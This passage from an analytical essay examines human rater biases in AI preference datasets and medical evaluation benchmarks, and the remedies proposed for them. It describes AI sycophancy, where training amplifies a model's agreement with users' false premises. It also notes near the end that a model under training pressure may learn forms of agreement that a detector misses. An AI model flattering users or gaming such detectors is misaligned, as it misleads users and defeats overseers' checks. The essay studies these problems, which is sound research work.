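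Community Alignment's margin was still small (+0.7) among its English-language examples, so language doesn't seem to explain it. But the datasets differ in more than the raters' roles. Community Alignment's annotators wrote some of the prompts themselves, so they weren't always rating answers to a stranger's prompt. Its answers also differed less in agreeableness, which gave annotators less of a choice on that trait.

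The individual margins are uncertain too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every combination with more than 100 comparisons, but they don't give the number of comparisons for most of them. If Community Alignment had only slightly more than 100 comparisons for invalid moral claims, a margin of −2.3 could easily be due to chance. The difference between that margin and +23.4 would probably still be too large to attribute to chance.

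Community Alignment's results look less favourable when broken down further. Among its American annotators, the margin was +10.1 points on invalid factual claims and only +3.4 on valid ones, the opposite of what one would hope. The first figure is based on only about 125 choices, because each choice among four answers counts as three of the 375 comparisons. The result casts doubt on whether these annotators were free of agreement bias, but the sample is too small to show that they had it.

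### Wrong agreement and wrong contradiction

The margins also combine raters' dislike of answers that contradict users who are right with their tolerance of answers that agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count each kind of error separately, so one can calculate how often raters chose the faulty answer when only one of the two answers contained that error.

| Dataset | Chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Chose the answer that wrongly contradicted |
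|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

If raters cared only about accuracy and noticed wrong agreement and wrong contradiction equally well, they would choose the faulty answer less than half the time in both columns, and at about the same rate. In all three datasets, raters were more forgiving of wrong agreement. Even in Community Alignment, where the overall margin was close to zero, they chose a wrongly agreeing answer as often as its rival but usually rejected a wrongly contradicting one.

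The earlier worked example had a pull towards the user's view and a weight on accuracy, both measured in log-odds. If the two errors are mirror images, the table gives rough values for each:

- In Chatbot Arena, the pull towards the user is about 0.6 and the weight on accuracy about 0.4.
- In HH-RLHF, they are about 0.3 and close to 0.
- In Community Alignment, both are about 0.2.

The pull in Chatbot Arena includes self-agreement, because the voter holds the belief in question.

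However, wrong agreement and wrong disagreement may differ in other ways. People know their own lives, so they can easily catch an answer that wrongly contradicts them about those, but an answer that wrongly agrees with them about medicine or history is harder to catch. Answers that disagree may also contain lectures or refusals, which raters could dislike. Random grading errors would pull every figure in the table towards 50%, but if the grader tends to mistake warmth for agreement, raters who merely like warmth will seem to like wrong agreement.

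Subject to those reservations, the datasets support a weaker version of Sharma and colleagues' finding. Raters tend to favour responses that side with the user, but this preference varies with the set-up and is often too weak to outweigh accuracy. Even a weak preference can matter, because strong optimization pressure can amplify it, as in the earlier illustration of training. However, that illustration assumed the same preference on every prompt, which these datasets contradict, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the choices to test this.

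Their analysis cannot show whether experts would lean less. They describe the raters as real users, crowdworkers and annotators from five countries, and don't mention any vetting for subject knowledge in any of the three datasets. Some Chatbot Arena voters must be physicians or lawyers, but the analysis doesn't identify them.

### An early comparison of crowdworkers and "experts"

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) was one of the first studies to have crowdworkers and experts judge the same AI answers. Its 20 experts each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they were not specialists in the subjects they judged. Wu and Aji deliberately picked 40 questions that needed no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress. By the definition used here, the experts were well-educated lay people rather than domain experts.

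GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question. Some were correct and others contained planted errors, such as an invented name or advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The 377 crowdworkers together judged all 5,280 comparisons, and the experts judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate, which the next table shows.

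| Expected result | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct long answer beats long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Long answer with major errors beats correct short answer | 58% | 31% |
| Long answer with one minor error beats correct short answer | 65% | 65% |

The experts were much better than the crowdworkers at rejecting serious errors. But when the longer answer contained a single minor error, such as a made-up name, they preferred it to the correct short answer as often as the crowdworkers did. They may have missed the error or thought the extra detail was worth it.

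Wu and Aji found that the experts had the weakest overall bias towards length of any judges they tested, including two AI models. But when the experts rated helpfulness separately, their ratings implied that a long correct answer would beat a short correct one 79% of the time, compared with 59% for crowdworkers. Longer answers are often more helpful, but the experts' accuracy ratings are harder to defend. Those ratings implied that the long answer would win 69% of the time, even though both answers were correct.

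Agreement between the two groups was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. The experts made as few as 28 comparisons for some of the 12 versions, so the percentages are approximate. The study also can't measure agreement bias, since a question about dealing with stress contains no opinion to agree with. It does show how an expert could reward agreement by accident. If the answer that blames the tablet also gives three paragraphs of advice on changing prescriptions, a physician who misses the dates may prefer it for its detail.

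### What "expert" means in newer datasets

MultiPref has the best design for comparing the groups, because two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MultiPref's organisers judged expertise by education, such as whether an annotator had a bachelor's or graduate degree. Someone with a degree, even in the right subject, is not necessarily a practising physician. The number of annotators is unclear, because *Diverging Preferences* reports 189 and *ResponseRank* reports 227.

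NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The requirements for becoming an annotator vary by subject. Annotators could use internet search but not language models, and they justified each choice in a sentence or two.

| Dataset or subset | Requirement for the more qualified raters | Did lay raters judge the same answers? | Published agreement (kappa) |
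|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji's answers | Master's degree in any subject | Yes, for 200 comparisons | 0.08, between the two groups |
| MultiPref | Judged by education, such as a bachelor's or graduate degree | Yes, for all 10,461 pairs | 0.27, across all raters |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | Degree in a relevant subject | No | 0.89, after filtering |
| HelpSteer3, code | Work experience in software engineering | No | 0.90, after filtering |
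| HelpSteer3, other languages | Fluency in the language | No | 0.86, after filtering |
| HelpSteer3, general | No extra requirement | Not applicable | 0.90, after filtering |

HelpSteer3's agreement figures don't show that its raters agree far more than MultiPref's, because the way its ratings were filtered ensures high agreement. Three to five people rated each sample, and Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings closest to one another. They then dropped any sample where those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. The science specialists agreed no better than the general annotators, but the filtering makes this comparison nearly useless too.

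If most raters show agreement bias, the filter could remove the correct ratings. Suppose five physicians compare the two answers about headaches. Three overlook the dates and rate the agreeing answer as better, by 2, 2 and 3 points. The other two notice the dates and rate the correcting answer as better, by 2 and 3 points. The filter discards the two correct ratings, and the dataset records a clear preference for the wrong answer. The filter would also discard the ratings of two careless physicians who disagreed with a correct majority.

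Zhang and colleagues classed about 39% of MultiPref's pairs as diverging, meaning that raters differed on which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers read a sample of 50 such pairs to look for the causes, allowing more than one per pair. They found that differing views on length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the sample, differing views on format in 20%, and different readings of an unclear request in 20%. Factual or other errors contributed in only 14%.

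Zhang and colleagues do not list agreement with the user among their ten causes of disagreement, but some of those causes may include it. In one example, the user asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer says that Latinos, like everyone else, can experience both privilege and oppression. The other says that the question's assumption is wrong. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a disagreement between two kinds of refusal, but it is also a disagreement about how firmly to correct the user's premise.

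Their figures pool all four raters, so they don't show whether experts disagreed with crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) separates the two groups. The two crowdworkers agreed with each other, and the two experts with each other, on only 2,885 pairs, or 27.6%. The study restricts its main analysis to these pairs and still finds large disagreement between the groups on individual items. But replacing the crowdworkers' labels with the experts' did not change the rank of any of the six models compared.

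Experts may still be worth the money despite that last result, because a ranking of six models averages over thousands of prompts, most of which probably contain no mistaken claim. Experts could reject every answer that agrees with a mistaken claim without changing the ranking. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so disagreements that cancel out in a ranking can still affect training.

### The missing measurement

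No published analysis appears to compare agreement bias between experts and crowdworkers, and no preference dataset appears to record what raters believed about a claim before they read the answers. The datasets above show that people with more training choose differently and catch more serious errors, but not whether those people favour answers that match the user's beliefs or their own.

MultiPref could fill part of this gap without new ratings. A researcher could run the grader from Bhattacharjee and colleagues on MultiPref's prompts, select the pairs in which only one answer wrongly agrees with the user, and compare the experts' choices with the crowdworkers'. Both groups judged the same answers, so differences in content could not explain any disagreement between them.

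MultiPref might have enough pairs for a rough comparison of experts and crowdworkers. In Chatbot Arena, at least a quarter of the sampled conversations contained a gradable claim, and in about a fifth of those, exactly one answer agreed inappropriately. If MultiPref is similar, it has around 500 usable pairs, with about 1,000 choices by each group. That would be enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points between the groups, but not one of two or three.

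MultiPref's raters also recorded which answer they thought more truthful, which could serve as a crude substitute for their beliefs. Take an expert who chooses the answer blaming the tablet:

- If the expert also marked that answer as more truthful, they probably shared the patient's mistake or missed the dates. Self-agreement is possible.
- If the expert marked the correcting answer as more truthful but still preferred the other, they knowingly gave up accuracy for something else. User-agreement is possible, and so is a liking for the answer's tone or length.

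Adding a truthfulness rating would improve on recording the choice alone, but raters give it after reading both answers, so it may reflect a belief that a persuasive answer has just created. Raters may also mark their favourite as more truthful because they prefer it, just as Mahoney's referees barely separated their ratings of a paper's methods from their overall verdict. And when an expert chooses the correcting answer and marks it as truthful, we still can't tell whether the expert is right or only agreeing with their own view.

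HelpSteer3's written justifications might help with that last problem. A rater who writes that the headaches began before the first tablet has evidently checked the dates, while one who writes that such tablets rarely cause headaches is relying on a prior opinion. But the justification a rater writes may not be the real reason for the choice. HelpSteer3 also has no lay ratings of the same answers, so it can't be used to measure what difference the specialists made.

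New data would have to include each rater's opinion before they see the answers, but some raters may not have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion by making one up from available cues. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A physician asked how often a particular tablet causes headaches might likewise invent a figure, then feel committed to it when choosing an answer. Asking the same question twice, some weeks apart, would help to identify physicians who had a stable belief to begin with. Asking some physicians only after they had rated the answers would show whether the question had changed their choices.

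## Trials of ways to reduce the biases

Most controlled trials of remedies come from peer review. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviewed 52 published experiments run inside working journals, conferences and funding agencies, and found that interventions often changed what reviewers did but seldom changed their core judgments of the work. At an economics journal, a $100 payment for meeting a four-week deadline cut the median review time from 35.5 to 27.2 days without measurably changing referees' recommendations. An emergency-medicine journal gave some new reviewers a top-rated mentor for their first three reviews. Editors rated the mentored group's reviews 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for other new reviewers.

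These results are discouraging for a developer who hopes that higher pay or general training will make ratings less biased. But the trials measured the speed and quality of reviews, not whether reviewers favoured conclusions they already held, so a remedy aimed at a particular bias might still work.

### Hiding names, results and the user's view

Hiding an author's name should stop reviewers from anchoring on a reputation. In the trials that Boudreau reviews, visible names affected judgments, but hiding them made reviewers harsher in some trials and kinder in others. The *American Economic Review* hid the authors' names on about half of roughly 1,500 manuscripts, and accepted 10.6% of those and 14.1% of the rest. At the *BMJ*, a medical journal, the odds that a reviewer recommended rejection were about half as high when the names were hidden.

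In the *BMJ* trial, the editors also tested reviewers' accuracy by planting eight errors in the manuscript. Reviewers mentioned about two of them on average, whether or not they knew who the authors were. At a conference on decision research, senior authors' abstracts scored higher when reviewers saw the names, but this advantage largely disappeared when they didn't. Neither set of scores predicted how highly observers rated the accepted talks, though a link would have been hard to detect because the weaker abstracts had already been rejected.

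Developers can easily hide which model wrote an answer, and the clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* made their choices blind. Hiding the model may not fully work if raters recognise its style. In the economics trial, referees correctly guessed who wrote about 46% of the manuscripts that had author names hidden.

Hiding the results is harder to do when physicians are rating answers. Mahoney's referees who saw no results could still grade the methods, but a physician who can't see an answer's conclusion has little left to rate.

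A developer could also hide the user's stated view to try to reduce user-agreement. The physician would read about the tablet, the headaches and the dates, but not that the patient blames the tablet. None of the peer-review trials tests anything like this. The answers may still give the view away, for example by opening with "You're right to suspect the tablet." The physician also could no longer judge how well an answer responds to the patient's worry. To address this, one physician could check the medical content without seeing the patient's theory while another reads the whole conversation. Neither arrangement would affect self-agreement, because hiding the patient's view doesn't change what the physician already believes about such tablets.

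### Recording an answer before seeing another

Asking experts to write down an estimate before they see anyone else's should reduce anchoring and over-trust, because it gives them a starting point of their own. The written estimates also give researchers a record of the experts' prior beliefs, which the preference datasets lack.

Experts who write down their own estimate first still move towards other people's. Boudreau describes two grant competitions at Harvard Medical School in which Lane and colleagues had reviewers score proposals independently, then showed them a range of invented scores presented as those of colleagues. Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.75 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.43. A small comparison group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed their scores.

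Boudreau reports that reviewers moved towards the invented scores in 99.7% of cases. This probably means that only 2 of the 761 cases moved the other way. It can't mean that nearly all reviewers changed their scores if they had to give whole numbers, because the average changes were smaller than one point. Boudreau treats such shifts as a change in behaviour that adds no information about quality. They would still affect AI training, because a reward model would learn from the revised score whatever the reviewer privately thought.

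Every reviewer in these competitions recorded a score first, so the experiments can't show whether people who skip that step move even further. They do suggest training on the first score and using the revised one only to study influence, as a simple precaution. This discards improvements when the second opinion is good, as it was for the pathologists whose average error fell after they saw an AI system's estimate. Recording an opinion may also make a rater more attached to it, which would reduce anchoring but increase confirmation bias.

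Martínez and Martínez suggest using anchoring to improve judgment. People tend to neglect base rates, but if a physician first sees a reliable one, such as how often patients in drug trials reported headaches, it pulls their estimate towards that figure. Martínez and Martínez cite evidence that this makes estimates more accurate. On a rating platform, somebody would have to choose the figure, and a poor choice would bias every rater in the same direction.

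### Considering the opposite

The usual remedy for confirmation bias is to make people look for reasons they might be wrong. In guided reflection, a physician works through alternative diagnoses with the help of a mentor or a set of prompts. Physicians using the "consider-the-opposite" technique look for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Martínez and Martínez report growing evidence that structured reflection can improve diagnosis, provided it matches the bias involved.

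Two randomised experiments tested related ideas on people judging AI answers. In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) first gave 192 online workers four two-option questions each, on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. Participants answered each question and said how sure they were, then questioned a language model and answered again. They knew that the model was usually right. When asked directly, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option.

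| | Participants' final accuracy | Increase in the odds they gave the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read arguments for both options | 73% | about 3 times |
| Did not read them | 69% | about 5 times |
| Model alone | 75% | – |

The arguments made participants follow the model less, but the overall four-point gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The arguments did help on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, raising accuracy there by about 16 points if the whole gain came from those questions. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, although they cite an earlier study that found the same pattern with AI judges.

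Participants ended with the right answer in 72 cases where the model was wrong, but not always through their own judgment. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, participants caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or did both. A model that made the same mistake consistently would have been harder to catch.

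The physician comparing two answers about headaches already sees an argument on each side. Recchia and colleagues' result gives some reason to think this helps, and that a developer should avoid pairs in which both answers accept the patient's premise. But their participants were non-experts, and the questions were chosen to be too hard for them. A physician with a firm opinion might read the opposing argument only to find fault with it.

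In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had time to check GPT-4's answers. Each answered 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks. For each question, they recorded how likely they thought each option was, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, so the list did not help.

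After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some of them stood to earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, suggesting that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Online sources may instead mislead everybody on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Ten people researched the questions without AI, and their accuracy on those questions could have helped to settle this, but the paper gives only their overall accuracy, which was also 73%. Two of the ten scored close to 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers.

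HelpSteer3's annotators could also search the internet while rating. Given Recchia and colleagues' result, such checking may not correct a first impression, though specialists may be better at recognising evidence against it.

### Panels and opposed views

Boudreau found that core judgments seldom change, with the choice of reviewers as the main exception. In one of his earlier experiments, small random differences in how close a reviewer's field was to a proposal shifted scores by nearly a point. Choosing raters with opposed views might therefore do more than instructing them. It also targets self-agreement directly, because two camps can't both impose their beliefs.

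The camps could discuss each answer or simply vote. Boudreau describes a trial by Fogelholm and colleagues at the Academy of Finland which suggests that discussion adds little. Two panels with matched expertise judged the same 65 grant proposals. Two members of each panel scored each proposal separately, then the panel met and agreed on a final score. The two panels' final scores differed by two or more points on a six-point scale for 26% of proposals. When the researchers instead averaged the two separate scores within each panel, the gap was that large for only 14%. Averaging produces fewer extreme scores, which may explain some of the improvement, but agreement between the panels, corrected for chance, was 0.23 with either method.

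Fogelholm and colleagues matched their panels for expertise and did not recruit people who disagreed, so their trial can't show what opposed views would add. The earlier illustration of raters' choices gives some idea of this. Suppose that the answer blaming the tablet is wrong, and that the physicians feel no pull towards the patient's view, feel a pull of 1 from their own belief, and give accuracy a weight of 0.8.

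| Physicians on the panel | Votes for the wrong answer | Resulting log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All hold the correct belief | 14% | −1.80 |
| Half hold each belief | 35% | −0.64 |
| All hold the mistaken belief | 55% | 0.20 |

The mixed panel prevents the worst outcome, in which the reward model prefers the wrong answer, but does much worse than a panel of physicians who all hold the correct view. It is worth using when nobody knows which camp is correct, but not when the evidence has settled the matter and the developer has to seek out people who reject it. A split between the camps would also show the developer which questions are disputed. The developer could then send those questions for a proper review of the evidence instead of averaging out the disagreement.

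### Scoring criteria written in advance

Fixed criteria leave fewer decisions open to a rater's beliefs. A physician checking whether an answer mentions that the patient's headaches began before the first tablet has little room to favour answers that fit their own theory. Criteria that experts write before anyone has chosen the better answer also can't be a justification for that choice, unlike the rubrics in *ClinAlign*, which a model drafted from the physicians' votes.

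HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, is the best-studied example. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote criteria for its conversations. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria. HealthDay's figure is higher, probably because it includes criteria shared between conversations more than once. An answer gains or loses points for each criterion it meets, as judged by a language model, GPT-4.1.

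To check the grader, physicians judged some of the same answers against the same criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed these 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. They note that agreement between physicians was 55 to 75% in HealthBench's own report. In the raw data, usually two physicians judged each case, and they were divided on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement would be expected by chance, because 77% of all judgments were that the answer met the criterion. Two physicians who each chose "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases. By a rough calculation, agreement corrected for chance was a little under 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

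Only 2.4% of the variation in judgments came from some physicians being generally stricter than others. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Self-agreement could be part of that remainder, since a physician with strong views on one drug would judge differently only when that drug came up. But the remainder also includes carelessness and chance, and nobody recorded the physicians' views.

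Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. This is surprising if physicians disagree because they hold rival beliefs, since those beliefs should differ most on uncertain questions. One explanation is that the criteria for such questions tend to be about whether the answer mentions the uncertainty, so a physician doesn't have to take a side. If so, well-chosen criteria can prevent raters' opinions from affecting the score.

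Vague criteria allow those opinions to affect judgments again. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that someone must still interpret. A physician who blames the tablet could find "the tablet is the likely cause" suitably cautious, while a colleague marks it as overconfident.

Even perfect agreement would not show that physicians are right. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, examined 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two clinicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer was factually accurate. The clinicians disagreed on 1,258 cases, about a quarter. All three judges agreed on 3,380, or 66%. Even if all of those shared verdicts are correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66%, if it was wrong on every other case, to 100%, if it was right on every other case. HealthBench contains no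 evidence beyond clinicians' opinions that could narrow this range. If some of the shared verdicts are wrong, the lower limit is below 66%.

Fixed criteria can build in the beliefs of the people who write them. HealthBench's agreement figures cover only 34 general criteria that several physicians validated. One physician's opinion could more easily shape the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, criticizes HealthBench's developers for writing and weighting the criteria without explaining why one matters more than another.

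Shared professional beliefs can also enter the criteria used to judge answers. Kaul and Khurshid analysed HealthBench Professional, a later test based on conversations with medical professionals, and traced about 86% of its clinical criteria to guidelines or similar documents. Studies of care find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time. Guidelines usually rest on more evidence than one physician's hunch, so basing criteria on them should reduce individual self-agreement, but a guideline can be out of date or fit a patient badly.

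Kaul and Khurshid give the example of an 87-year-old woman whose swollen feet were a side effect of one of her heart drugs. An AI system that relies on guidelines advised a higher dose of her diuretic, a drug that removes fluid. Her physician stopped the drug causing the swelling and reduced the diuretic. Graders who faithfully applied a criterion rewarding the standard treatment for swelling would all have favoured the worse answer.

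### A penalty for endorsing false premises

Another approach leaves the raters' choices alone and corrects the reward model's scores. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a premise that someone has marked as false:

corrected score = r − λ·A

Here r is the original score, A is 1 if the answer endorses the false premise and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. The penalty applies whether the raters' bias came from user-agreement or self-agreement.

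The aim is to stop training from making the model agree with false premises more often than it did before, while changing the result of training as little as possible. Shapira and colleagues prove that one penalty does this for each prompt:

λ = (1/β) · ln(M₁ / M₀), or 0 if that is negative

β is the optimization pressure. M₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers that the untrained model gives, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the earlier illustration, where agreeing answers scored 0.3 higher and training raised agreement from 30% to 90%, the formula gives a penalty of exactly 0.3, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. It does not bring agreement below 30%, so any sycophancy that the model had before this stage remains.

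Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Agreement can still change a lot on individual prompts. Suppose agreeing answers lead by 0.5 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, and the model starts at 30% agreement on both. With β at 10, a shared penalty of about 0.38 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 58% on the first prompt and falls to 2% on the second.

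Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several answers. Another model or a measurement of the language model's internal activity has to detect agreement. An answer can endorse a premise just by working within it, for example by listing alternatives to the tablet without questioning whether it is to blame. A model under strong training pressure may learn whatever forms of agreement the detector misses.

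In medicine, physicians would probably decide which premises are false. If they share the patient's mistaken belief about a drug, they won't mark the premise as false, so no penalty will apply and agreement in the illustration will rise to 90% as before. If they wrongly mark a true premise as false, the penalty will keep agreement at 30% instead of letting training raise it to 90%, and the model will go on contradicting patients who are right.

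Marking premises is a narrower task than choosing between answers. A physician can do it before seeing any answer, so a fluent paragraph can't sway the decision, and a developer can ask for a source. The dates are enough to show that the tablet didn't cause headaches that began two weeks before the first dose. But a physician who is wrong about how often the tablet causes headaches may cite a guideline that contains the same mistake.
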